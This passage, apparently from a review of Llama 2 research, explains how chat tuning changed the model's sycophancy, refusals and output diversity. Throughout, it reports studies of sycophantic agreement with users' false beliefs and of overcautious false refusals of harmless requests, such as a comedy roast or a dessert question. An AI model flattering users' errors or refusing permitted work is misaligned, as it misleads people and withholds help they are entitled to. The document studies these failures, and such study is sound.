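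Without steering or a system prompt, the 13B chat model gave the sycophantic option an average probability of 0.63. A system prompt that asked for sycophancy raised this to 0.67, and one that discouraged it lowered it to 0.60. Subtracting the steering vector lowered the probability to 0.56, but adding the vector also lowered it, to 0.60. Each score is an average over only 50 questions, so small differences may be noise. Panickssery and colleagues used the 7B base model only as another source of steering vectors, so there is no base score to compare with the 0.63. Davinci's 53.7% is not comparable because it came from a different mixture of questions and a model with different pretraining.

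Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, compared the base and chat models at all three released sizes to see whether models share the biases people show in surveys. One of these is acquiescence, the tendency to say yes to a leading question. For example, one original question asked whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The leading version began "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now" and offered yes or no as answers.

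Tjuatja and colleagues used 176 such pairs of questions. They sampled 50 valid answers to each version at a temperature of 1 and measured how much more often a model chose the first option, which was "yes" in the leading version. They also tested four other survey biases, and typing errors and scrambled letters that shouldn't affect people's answers.

The base models were more likely than the chat models to change their answers when the wording became leading, which is the opposite of what one would expect if Meta's training had made the model generally more agreeable. Typing errors and scrambled letters usually affected the chat models more. In the 29 settings where both models in a pair changed significantly, the chat model changed more in 23, and its average change was 81% larger.

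The larger effect of typing errors makes it harder to explain the acquiescence result by firmer answers alone. If all the chat models' answers had simply been harder to change, typing errors should have changed them less too. Tjuatja and colleagues also tested whether a model's uncertainty was linked to how much its answers changed. They found no link in seven of the nine models and only a weak one in the 70B base model.

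Acquiescence is slightly different from sycophancy, though. A leading question suggests the expected answer, but no user has stated their beliefs or objected to a reply. The result is evidence about agreement with a cue in the prompt, but not about how the pairs would respond if a user challenged their answers.

Tjuatja and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to RLHF, because Solar, an instruction-tuned version of the 70B base model, showed no clear effect of instruction tuning. But Solar's fine-tuning data differed from Meta's, as they acknowledge, so Meta's supervised fine-tuning could still have caused some of the change.

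### When preference optimization raises sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive that preference optimization makes a model agree more with false beliefs when agreeing answers are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers. They call the starting model the "base policy", but in practice it is usually a supervised fine-tuned model, not a base model like Llama 2's.

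Here is an invented example. A user states a false belief, and the starting model has three kinds of reply.

| Reply | Share of replies | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees warmly and persuasively | 5% | 3 |
| Agrees carelessly | 15% | 0 |
| Corrects the user | 80% | 1 |

The model agrees 20% of the time. Corrections have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.75, so the reward model might appear to favour the truth. But the very best scores all go to agreement. If a developer samples $K$ replies and keeps the best, the chosen reply agrees if at least one of them is warm and persuasive, or if all of them are careless. The probability is

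$$1 - 0.95^K + 0.15^K$$

With $K = 2$, agreement falls to 12%, because the reward model usually scores a correction higher than a careless reply. Agreement rises to 40% with $K = 10$ and exceeds 99% with $K = 100$. The same reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy under mild selection and increase it under strong selection.

Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty follows a similar rule. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's replies that agree. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the agreeing replies and $m_0$ the average over the corrections, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. At the optimum, the share of replies that agree is

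$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

This is larger than $p$ exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. In the example, $\beta = 1$ gives $m_1 = 5.77$ and $m_0 = 2.72$, so agreement rises from 20% to 35%. With a much stronger penalty, $\beta = 10$, agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19.7%. The change also depends on how often the model agreed at the start, since optimization has little to amplify if the model almost never agreed.

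Shapira and colleagues trace the reward to how annotators judge pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, and to how strong those preferences are. Suppose that annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in 90% of these pairs, but only 1% of the time in the other 10%. They favour agreement in 54% of judgments overall. But the average log-odds of choosing agreement are slightly negative, at $-0.09$, because the strong rejections in a few pairs outweigh the slight preferences for agreement in the rest. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would therefore still give corrections the higher average score.

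Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using questions that included a user's mistaken view. For each question, they generated 64 replies with an instruction to agree with the user and 64 with an instruction to correct the user, then scored them with three public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Correction scored higher on most prompts, so training could increase or decrease agreement overall. The instructions may also have changed the style of the replies, so some of the difference in reward might be due to an encouraging tone.

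They then selected the best of $N$ answers from a supervised model based on Llama 3. Sycophancy rose with $N$ on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell where it scored correction higher. The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning answers, so this is not fully independent evidence, although the answers came from different models. A PPO version of the supervised model was also more sycophantic than the original. That comparison is closer to actual training, but it comes from a single pair of checkpoints.

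Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed results in 2023. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons and used GPT-4 to label them for 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, though people also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

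They also measured sycophancy while optimizing answers with the preference model behind Claude 2. Reinforcement learning made the model give more sycophantic feedback and repeat users' mistakes about poets more often. With best-of-$N$ selection, a different starting model repeated those mistakes less often and was less affected by suggested answers. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

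### What this implies for Llama 2-Chat

Meta didn't release its preference data or reward models, so outsiders can't check whether answers that agree with the user were over-represented among high-reward answers. Even the direction of the effect can depend on $K$, as the example shows, and Meta didn't publish $K$.

Meta's comparisons may have favoured agreement because its annotators judged answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models than independent judging, since someone who holds a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that shares it. Style could also have mattered. In a later evaluation against ChatGPT, Touvron and colleagues noticed that annotators sometimes preferred Llama 2-Chat's answer to a factual question for its style, even though both models had answered correctly. If annotators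 reward style when two answers are equally accurate, they might also prefer a gracious agreement to a blunt correction.

The false-premise prompts in Meta's safety training worked against sycophancy, because an annotator who knows that a premise is false has no belief of their own to defend when a response corrects it. The honesty instructions in the default system prompt also discourage sycophancy, so a test of the weights should include runs without that prompt.

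Llama 2-Chat would probably give up correct answers under challenge more often than its base model, because every released model that Yao and colleagues tested did so. It is much less clear that the chat model would agree more with opinions in the prompt, and the acquiescence results suggest it might agree less. Even a large difference on the challenge test wouldn't show that preference optimization caused it, because among the Tülu 3 models, the supervised one gave in the most.

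## Refusal: how much comes from safety tuning?

Refusal is probably the easiest difference to see between a Llama 2 base model and its chat version. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave the 7B models 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers were harmful. By that measure, 68.6% of the base model's answers were harmful and none of the chat model's were. Meta put safety material into every stage of the chat training, not just RLHF, so the gap could come from the training method, the content of the data, or both.

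### Safety demonstrations

Meta's annotators first wrote prompts they thought would draw an unsafe answer. The prompts covered illicit and criminal activities, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine and law. The annotators then wrote the answer the model should give. Touvron and colleagues told them to deal first with any immediate danger, then explain the risks, and then add further information if possible. Meta added these answers to its supervised fine-tuning data.

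The Llama 2 paper prints one safety example from this data, in which a user asks for a brutal roast with swearing. The annotator's answer begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot comply with that request" and recommends constructive feedback instead. This is arguably a false refusal, since the user wanted the insults and nobody else was involved. The model could learn from the annotator's answer before any preference training.

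Meta collected only a few thousand safety demonstrations before switching entirely to RLHF for safety training. By then, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, but it still complied with some requests it should have refused. SFT-v2, an early supervised version, wrote a complete scam email on request, while the final 2023 model declined. Touvron and colleagues present this as an example of what safety RLHF achieved. But this is only one prompt, and the two versions also differ by several rounds of helpfulness training.

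### Safety in the preference stage

For safety RLHF, annotators again wrote provocative prompts, but this time they compared pairs of the model's own answers and chose the safer one under Meta's guidelines. Both answers were safe in 47% of the comparisons and unsafe in 35%. In the other 18%, only the chosen answer was safe. Meta left out every comparison in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, so the safety reward model was never trained on a case where usefulness outweighed a safety problem.

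Meta also reused the annotators' prompts when it sampled answers for RLHF. More than 350 people took part in red teaming, and Meta used their conversations as additional data for fine-tuning and for training the reward models.

Touvron and colleagues compared two intermediate RLHF checkpoints, one trained with adversarial prompts and one without. The adversarial prompts raised safety scores and reduced the number of very low ones, while helpfulness scores stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the content of the prompts mattered, since both checkpoints were trained with RLHF. However, the scores came from Meta's own reward models, and the comparison doesn't include refusal rates.

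For PPO, Meta combined the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$ into one reward for an answer $g$ to a prompt $p$:

$$
R_c = \begin{cases} R_h & \text{if } p \text{ has no safety tag and } R_s \geq 0.15 \\ R_s & \text{in every other case} \end{cases}
$$

Meta tagged the prompts in its dataset that might lead to an unsafe answer. The reward $R_c$ was the safety score for tagged prompts and for any answer whose safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. Meta then applied the logit function, $\log(R_c/(1-R_c))$, and whitened the result to get the $\tilde{R}_c$ in the PPO objective.

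The tag can greatly change an answer's reward. In an example from Touvron and colleagues, an answer explaining how Ponzi schemes work and how their organizers set them up scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Without the tag, the reward is based on the helpfulness score, because the safety score is above the threshold, and equals $\log(0.98/0.02) = 3.9$ before whitening. With the tag, it is based on the safety score and equals $\log(0.21/0.79) = -1.3$. A flat refusal would probably do badly without the tag and well with it.

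On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, and 55% of all unsafe answers scored below it. On ordinary prompts, where unsafe answers are rarer, safe answers probably make up a larger share of those below the threshold.

### Safety context distillation

Meta's third technique, safety context distillation, trains the model to answer without a safety instruction as it would have answered with one. Meta generated the instructions from templates, using adjectives such as "responsible", "respectful" and "wise". In more pointed instructions, Meta told the model that the user's question "has been flagged as unsafe", or advised it, when in doubt, to point out what was problematic about a question. For some risk categories, Meta added an answer template, which raised safety scores more than a general instruction did.

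Touvron and colleagues found that distillation on ordinary helpful prompts could make answers worse and increase false refusals, so they used it only on adversarial prompts. Even on those prompts, it could turn a good answer into a vague one. They therefore kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

This check doesn't compare helpfulness. In one of the paper's examples of distillation errors, a user asks why the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant and suggests an insulting reason. The original answer corrects the user and explains that the symbol came from a cartoon by Thomas Nast. The distilled answer omits the history and lectures the user on stereotypes. A safety reward model could easily score the lecture higher.

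Context distillation, like rejection sampling, is hard to classify as either supervised or preference training, because the model imitates answers that a reward model has picked.

### Meta varies the amount of safety data

In Meta's most useful experiment on refusal, Touvron and colleagues trained six variants of the model on the same helpfulness data (about 0.9 million samples), adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 0.1 million safety samples. As the share of safety data grew, the average safety score improved greatly and the worst answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

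"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" describes varying the safety data "used in the RLHF stage", but it also says that the pretrained model was trained for two epochs using the procedure in the section on supervised fine-tuning. The training samples can't all be human-written demonstrations, since Meta had only 27,540 of those. They may have been answers chosen by annotators or a reward model. The model variants apparently learned by imitating answers, so the experiment shows what more safety data does under supervised training, but not what PPO adds.

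One test prompt asked for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. The model trained without safety data wrote insults and gave no warning. The table describes the other five answers and gives their reward-model scores.

| Share of safety data | Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Insults, with a brief warning | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10% | Insults, with a longer warning | 0.18 | 0.66 |
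| 25% | Declines, then offers milder jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 50% | Declines and suggests gentler humour | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100% | Declines and suggests gentler humour | 0.93 | 0.38 |

Touvron and colleagues write that the model learned to refuse such requests at 50%, but its answer at 25% already opens with a refusal, followed by some jokes.

The scores also show how PPO might have rewarded these answers. If the prompt had a safety tag, all three refusals would earn a higher reward than the insults. Without a tag, the 10% answer would narrowly pass the safety threshold and earn more than the refusals, because its helpfulness score is the highest. The 1% answer would fail the threshold and earn less than the refusals.

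Other harmless prompts led to refusals at different doses of safety data. The model played along with a role-play about strong opinions on pizza until the dose reached 100%, when it objected to the word "abomination". At 50%, it refused outright to answer a question about the taste of "sex in a pan", a dessert. At 100%, it warned against sexual activity with pans, and the safety reward model scored this absurd answer 0.92. These are single answers, so the exact doses mean little.

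### The false-refusal rate and users' objections

Touvron and colleagues trained a classifier to detect refusals and counted a refusal as false only if it cited an irrelevant safety concern. A reply that the model couldn't join a video call, for example, did not count. As they added safety data, the false refusal rate on ordinary helpfulness prompts rose from 0.006% to about 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight in a set of roughly 16,000 prompts. These refusals were too rare to visibly affect the average helpfulness score.

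They also wrote 210 borderline prompts that sounded dangerous but weren't, such as requests for a "bomb" party drink or a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet. The refusal rate on these prompts ranged from 15% to 27%, or about 32 to 57 prompts.

The lowest rate, 15%, presumably belongs to the variant trained without safety data, since the rate increased with the amount of that data. If so, over half of the borderline refusals seen with all the safety data would have occurred without any of it. Some may be classifier errors. The helpfulness data may also have contained refusals, especially if earlier chat models wrote some of it, and the base model may already have had some tendency to refuse.

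Some early users said they didn't believe the 0.05% figure. They argued that even two people would disagree more often than that about which requests were harmful, and collected examples of needless refusals. One reader replied that Meta had claimed this rate only for its helpfulness prompts.

Meta's figure and the users' experience are compatible. Suppose a fraction $b$ of someone's prompts are like Meta's borderline set and the rest are like its ordinary set. The expected false-refusal rate at the full dose is

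$$0.27\,b + 0.0005\,(1-b)$$

If 1% of prompts are borderline, the false-refusal rate is 0.32%, about six times Meta's figure. If 5% are borderline, it is 1.4%. Users looking for failures would have sent a much higher share of borderline prompts than that.

Many early users also had the default system prompt, and removing it cut full refusals of XSTest's safe questions from 38% to 14%. Some of the strangest examples came from another company's website and may not have reflected Meta's model alone. The 0.05% figure therefore shouldn't be quoted as Llama 2-Chat's false-refusal rate in general use. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that their safety tuning sometimes "goes too far".

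### Refusals from supervised examples alone

Supervised training on a small amount of safety data can produce both useful refusals and false ones. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the first-generation LLaMA 7B and 13B models and Falcon 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, with no preference training.

Without safety examples, the LLaMA 7B model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made its answers much less harmful, with no clear loss on general tests. With 2,000, it gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 safe questions from an early version of XSTest.

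At this highest dose, about 9% of the training data concerned safety, close to the 10% in Meta's full mixture. The false-refusal rates can't be compared directly because the models and questions differ, but a supervised model can become at least as overcautious as Llama 2-Chat.

Bianchi and colleagues suggest that such models may be reacting to alarming words, as Llama 2-Chat seemed to do on XSTest. They also found that models trained on unsafe questions, such as how to break into a house, were more likely to obey unsafe instructions than models trained on the same material written as instructions.

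The experiment isn't entirely free of preference training, because the safety answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The LLaMA models may have copied its style of refusing. Still, imitation was enough to transfer the behaviour without a separate reward model for the LLaMA models.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a later study of false refusals that analyses the structure of safety-tuning answers, also trained its own models. It used base models for its main experiments because developers don't disclose the safety data and training behind their released chat models, a limitation that also applies to Llama 2. The released models it tested varied widely. Mistral's 7B instruction-tuned model, version 0.3, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests, so chat models don't necessarily refuse often. The developer's choice of safety data is a likely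 reason for the difference.

### Base models refuse too

Base models refuse some harmful requests even without chat training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the instructions and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, so chat training in these pairs mostly raised refusals where they were appropriate. The harmless requests were ordinary, though, and borderline requests might have given a different result.

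Two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining data may have included ChatGPT's refusals. Readers of the post added that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data, and that the data for the next version of Qwen included instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models.

The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, is a better guide to Llama 2 because its data predate ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful instructions. Its refusals were often short and blunt, and some only claimed not to understand or not to know how, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. One suggestion in the discussion was that people online often say they can't help because they don't know how, and the base model had learned to predict this.

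To look for signs of refusal inside the models, Kissane and colleagues also measured the average difference in internal activity between harmful and harmless instructions. They then added this difference to the base models' activity while the models were answering. The base models refused more than 88% of the harmful requests, even when the difference came from a chat model. They conclude that chat training strengthened an existing mechanism in Qwen and Gemma. The evidence for LLaMA 1 was messier, and its chat training may have changed the mechanism more.

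The prompt also had a large effect on refusals. In a follow-up test, Pythia 12B, another base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite, the model refused all of them, though often by claiming not to understand. A base model predicts what the character in the text would say, and a polite assistant seems more likely to refuse than an unnamed writer. The apparent effect of chat training could therefore be large or small, depending on how the researcher prompts the base model.

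In Qi and colleagues' study, GPT-4 judged 31.4% of the Llama 2 7B base model's answers not to be harmful. That figure isn't a refusal rate, because some of those answers may have been nonsense or off topic. Kissane and colleagues corresponded with one of the study's researchers and report that the model did refuse some of the requests. Meta didn't filter toxic text out of Llama 2's pretraining data, partly because it expected the chat model to need fewer safety examples that way. If filtering makes a base model more likely to refuse, as some readers suspected with Gemma 2, the Llama 2 pairs may show a larger gap in refusal rates between base and chat models than pairs trained on filtered data.

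Developers can also teach refusal deliberately during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a method that turns harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. These conversations become part of the pretraining data. A researcher who compared a base model trained this way with its chat version might find little difference in refusals, even if the chat training included plenty of safety data.

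### The first few words of the answer

Qi and colleagues also measured where in an answer the Llama 2 7B models differed. They took harmful instructions $x$ with harmful answers $y$ that another model had written. At each position $k$, they compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the next token:

$$D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

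Here $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$. The difference was much larger in the first few tokens than later. Consistent with this, the chat model opened 96.1% of its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Text that begins with a refusal usually goes on to refuse, and the base model has already learned this from ordinary writing, so training can change the whole answer by changing its opening.

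A change of this kind would cost little under Meta's PPO objective. Suppose training raises the probability that an answer opens with a refusal from 5% to 96% and changes nothing else. The drift from the starting model is

$$0.96 \log\frac{0.96}{0.05} + 0.04 \log\frac{0.04}{0.95} = 2.7 \text{ nats}$$

Meta used a $\beta$ of 0.01 at 7B, which makes the penalty less than 3% of a standard deviation of the reward. If the safety reward model scores refusals even slightly higher than other responses, that difference could outweigh the penalty.

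But Qi and colleagues explain how either supervised fine-tuning or RLHF could cause the concentration in the first tokens, so it doesn't show that preference optimization was responsible. People who write demonstrations put the refusal at the start of the answer, so supervised training mostly changes the first tokens. In RLHF, the model learns from its own answers, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, it gets little further training on answers that open any other way.

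The pattern also depends on the details of the preference optimization method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. The staged version made unsafe text less likely at almost every position in the answer, and its total effect was about three times as large. Later in the answer, between positions 20 and 100, its average effect was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

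### Method or content?

Preference optimization probably produced many of Llama 2-Chat's refusals, since Meta did most of its safety work in that stage. But the same procedure can increase or reduce refusals, depending on which answers the reward model scores higher.

Take an invented supervised model that refuses 20% of the time when asked for something harmful. If the safety reward model ranks every refusal above every compliant answer, the best of 10 samples is a refusal unless all 10 comply, so the refusal rate among the selected answers is

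$$1 - 0.8^{10} = 89\%$$

Suppose the same model refuses a harmless request containing an alarming word 2% of the time. If Meta has tagged the prompt and the safety reward model again scores refusals highest, the rate rises to $1 - 0.98^{10} = 18\%$. If the prompt has no tag and the helpfulness reward model scores refusals lowest, a refusal is selected only when all 10 samples are refusals, which almost never happens. Touvron and colleagues give the rule about tags only for PPO, and it is unclear how they combined the two scores in rejection sampling. The principle still applies to both methods, since each makes high-scoring answers more common.

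The refusal gap in the Llama 2 pairs is therefore better evidence about the safety content of Meta's data than about preference optimization. The most direct support comes from Meta's six variants, which differed only in the amount of safety data. Bianchi and colleagues found much the same without preference training, and Meta's two RLHF checkpoints suggest that the content of the data mattered during RLHF too.

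The pairs don't measure the effect of the safety material exactly, because the base models may already refuse some requests and the system prompt can add further refusals. They also can't show whether RLHF makes a model more cautious than supervised training on the same material would. To test this, a researcher would have to change only the training method, then compare the models on harmful and borderline requests.

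## Output diversity: why do the chat model's answers vary less?

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from each other. The studies that measured it in the Llama 2 pairs found less of it in the chat models, and the evidence for this drop is strong. Nearly all of Llama 2-Chat's refusals open with the same few words, and its answers to harmless prompts are also more alike than the base model's. Supervised fine-tuning and the standard format of a chat answer look at least as important in causing the drop as preference optimization, though researchers often blame RLHF.

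### Four measures of variety

At each step of an answer, a model gives every possible next token a probability $p_i$. The entropy of that step is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero if one token is certain and $\log 2$ if two tokens each have probability 1/2. It is measured in nats, like KL divergence, or in bits if the logarithms are to base 2.

The branching factor converts entropy into a number of choices. If $\bar{H}_t$ is the average entropy at position $t$ over many sampled answers of $N$ tokens, then

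$$B = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \bar{H}_t\Big)$$

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, describe the branching factor as the effective number of plausible next tokens. If every step is a fair choice between two tokens, the branching factor is 2. Small differences in branching factor compound quickly over a text. A model with a branching factor of 1.2 has the equivalent of $1.2^{20} \approx 38$ equally likely ways to write 20 tokens, while a model with a branching factor of 3 has about 3.5 billion.

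Self-BLEU works on finished answers instead of probabilities. A researcher samples a batch of answers, checks how many of the short word sequences in each one also occur in the others, and averages the results. A higher score means the answers share more wording and so are less diverse. However, Self-BLEU treats two paraphrases of one idea as different.

The fourth measure, the number of distinct meanings, avoids this problem. The researcher groups answers that mean the same thing and counts the groups. Ten answers that recommend the same novel in different words count as one meaning.

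These measures can give conflicting results. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model splits evenly between two near-synonyms and continues in almost the same way after either, so the branching factor at that step is 2 although the answers are nearly identical. A second model chooses one token 99% of the time, which gives a branching factor of only 1.06, but the other token leads to a very different answer. Yang and colleagues count the second model as more diverse across samples. That seems generous, because a batch of 25 answers would lack the rare one 78% of the time. In their data, they found no consistent correlation between the branching factor and a common measure of distinct word sequences. A drop in one measure is therefore weak evidence of a drop in another.

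### Meta's comparison of SFT and RLHF

Touvron and colleagues at Meta compared the supervised model with successive RLHF versions. They sampled 25 answers to each of 10 creative and 10 factual prompts, at 15 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and calculated Self-BLEU for each model. Outsiders need this comparison most, but they can't repeat it without the supervised model.

On creative prompts such as "Write a poem", raising the temperature made answers more varied at about the same rate in the RLHF versions as in the supervised model. On factual prompts, such as questions about capital cities, temperature had less and less effect as RLHF went on, and the later models gave the same response even at high temperatures.

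RLHF also changed which temperature worked best. Temperature $T$ changes the probability of each token to

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

so a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. When Touvron and colleagues sampled between 10 and 100 answers from the RLHF model and kept the one with the highest reward, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3. At 1.25, a split of 90% to 10% between two tokens becomes 85% to 15%. This suggests that RLHF had made the model's distributions sharper, and that a higher temperature partly compensated. But "best" here means best for finding a high reward, which isn't the same as restoring the old variety.

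The difference between creative and factual prompts shows that RLHF did not sharpen every distribution by the same factor, so no single higher temperature would exactly undo the change. A user of the chat model can therefore get more varied poems by raising the temperature while the answers about capital cities stay fixed, which is usually what the user wants.

This comparison is better evidence about RLHF than any comparison of the released pairs, because it uses the supervised model that RLHF started from. The difference still reflects everything Meta did in the RLHF stage, including safety training and Ghost Attention. The comparison uses only ten prompts of each kind, and it leaves out the base model, so it can't show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed. Self-BLEU also doesn't measure whether the repeated factual answer is correct.

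### Customers, Grace Hopper and a startup CEO

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024), the best-known study of creativity in the Llama 2 pairs, compares the 7B base and chat models in three experiments, all at a temperature of 1. In the first, a marketing experiment, each model invented 100 customers, one at a time, and wrote each customer's review of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch.

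| | 7B base | 7B chat |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | Many, led by American, British and German | American, Chinese and a few Mexican |
| Myers-Briggs personality types | All 16 | 6 |
| Ages | Under 10 to nearly 70 | 28 to 35, with a strong preference for 32 |
| Gender | About 80% male | Nearly all female |
| Average length of review | 109 characters | 457 characters |
| Sentiment of reviews (−1 to +1) | −0.75 to +0.97 | Almost all near +1 |
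| Clusters of review sentences | 14 | 6 |

The chat model favoured a few first names, such as Emily and Samantha, and repeated several sentences word for word, including one that called the machine a game changer. These are large differences in content, so wording alone can't account for them. A company that wanted a realistic range of customers would get poor results from the chat model.

In the second experiment, both models continued the words "Grace Hopper was" for up to 128 tokens, 200 times each. (Hopper was a pioneer of computer programming.) On a map of the outputs, the chat model's formed four separate clusters, while the base model's were scattered. The average similarity between two outputs was 0.35 for the chat model and 0.16 for the base model. This score depends on which words the texts share, so the same biography retold in new words would score as less similar, although Mohammadi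 presents the score as a measure of meaning.

Mohammadi also tried to divert the chat model from its usual output by changing the end of one biography's opening from "She was" to "She was not". The first few tokens after the change had low probabilities, but the model soon returned to one of its usual continuations. Mohammadi compares these continuations to attractor states, which a physical system tends to return to after a disturbance. The example covers only one type of change, but it is consistent with the model having four standard biographies.

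The third experiment measured entropy directly. Each model continued the prompt "Steve is the CEO of a startup company" 100 times, for 64 tokens each time. Mean entropy was 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.12. These means are equivalent to choosing among about 2.8 and 1.9 equally likely tokens at each step.

Mohammadi included only the five most likely tokens in each calculation, which probably understates the gap. If a model gives 100 tokens a probability of 1% each, its true entropy is 6.6 bits. The five largest terms add up to only 0.33 bits, so a very uncertain step looks like a confident one. Steps like this should be more common in the base model.

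The prompt format is a bigger concern. Mohammadi used the chat template only in the first experiment, so in the other two the chat model was continuing raw text, although both models received the same input. In the first experiment, the default system prompt could have produced some of the cheerful reviews, if the template included it.

Mohammadi attributes the loss of variety to RLHF, and to PPO in particular. The explanation is based on an invented example in which a model chooses between two names for a chatbot, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.4. A simplified update rule raises the probability of the higher-reward name from 50% to 83% in two steps. Mohammadi acknowledges that real PPO has safeguards against this, such as clipping. The example shows how PPO could reduce variety, but the experiments can't separate PPO's effect from that of the rest of the chat training, including distillation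 from the 70B model.

### Where in the answer the variety disappears

Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor for Llama 2 at 13B and 70B, and for Llama 3. Their main tasks were multiple-choice questions, writing that had to avoid certain words, news articles, stories, and continuing strings of random tokens. They sampled 50 answers to each prompt at temperature 1, leaving out the least likely tokens at each step, and used the official chat template for the chat models.

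At the start of an answer, the branching factor was around 12 for base models and 1.2 for chat models. Over the whole answer, it was typically two to five times as high for base models as for chat models. Yang and colleagues found that chat training affected the branching factor far more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did on every task. The values are lower bounds because 50 samples miss some rare continuations, but the ratios between base and chat models should be more reliable.

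The gap is largest at the start partly because the base model's branching factor falls as it writes. The chat model's usually falls too, but from a much lower level. This decline seems to be common to models that condition on their own text. Yang and colleagues tested this by replacing the first 30 or 60 tokens of an answer with random tokens and letting the model continue. The branching factor jumped at the replacement and then generally fell again in both base and chat models. They changed only the source of the earlier text, so the decline along an answer can't be a product of chat training. Chat training does lower the starting level and make the early fall steeper.

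Researchers who compare the base and chat models on only the first few words of each answer will find a much bigger difference in diversity than those who average over a long answer, even with the same models and prompts.

### Few token choices change

Despite the large drop in variety, the base and chat models usually agree on the most likely next token. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, gave 1,000 prompts to Llama 2-Chat 7B and had it pick its most likely token at every step. For each token, they then gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's choice.

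The base model also ranked that token first 77.7% of the time, and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember", "cannot" and "sorry". Factual words, such as the name of a dog breed, were usually the base model's first choice as well. The two models' predictions differed most near the start of an answer and grew closer as it went on, much as they did on harmful instructions. Lin and colleagues conclude that chat training mainly teaches an assistant's style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining.

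The two models can write different answers even though they agree on 77.7% of tokens. In a 200-token answer, the base model would prefer a different token at about 45 positions. If these were spread evenly, the first would come after four or five tokens, and the base model would write a different answer from then on. This divergence doesn't appear in the test because the base model predicts each token from the chat model's answer so far, not from its own.

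The base and chat models can also agree on most top tokens while differing greatly in how much their answers vary. Suppose both models rank the same token first, but the base model gives it a probability of 30% and the chat model 95%. Lin and colleagues would count this as no change in rank. But in 12 samples, the chat model would choose that token about 11 times and the base model about four.

Juzek and Ward (2024) provide a useful check because they ran both models on the same text instead of having them write their own. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* examines the sudden spread of words such as "delve" and "intricate" in scientific abstracts. They took 10,000 abstracts of medical papers from 2020, had ChatGPT-3.5 write its own versions, and calculated the entropy per word of the 7B base and chat models on both sets.

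| Entropy per word | 7B base | 7B chat |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Abstracts by ChatGPT | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The chat model's entropy was 35% lower than the base model's on the human abstracts and 46% lower on ChatGPT's. The 35% drop is more informative about diversity, because the human abstracts contain no assistant's greeting and none of the chat model's usual phrases. The way the chat model opens its own answers therefore can't be the only reason they vary less.

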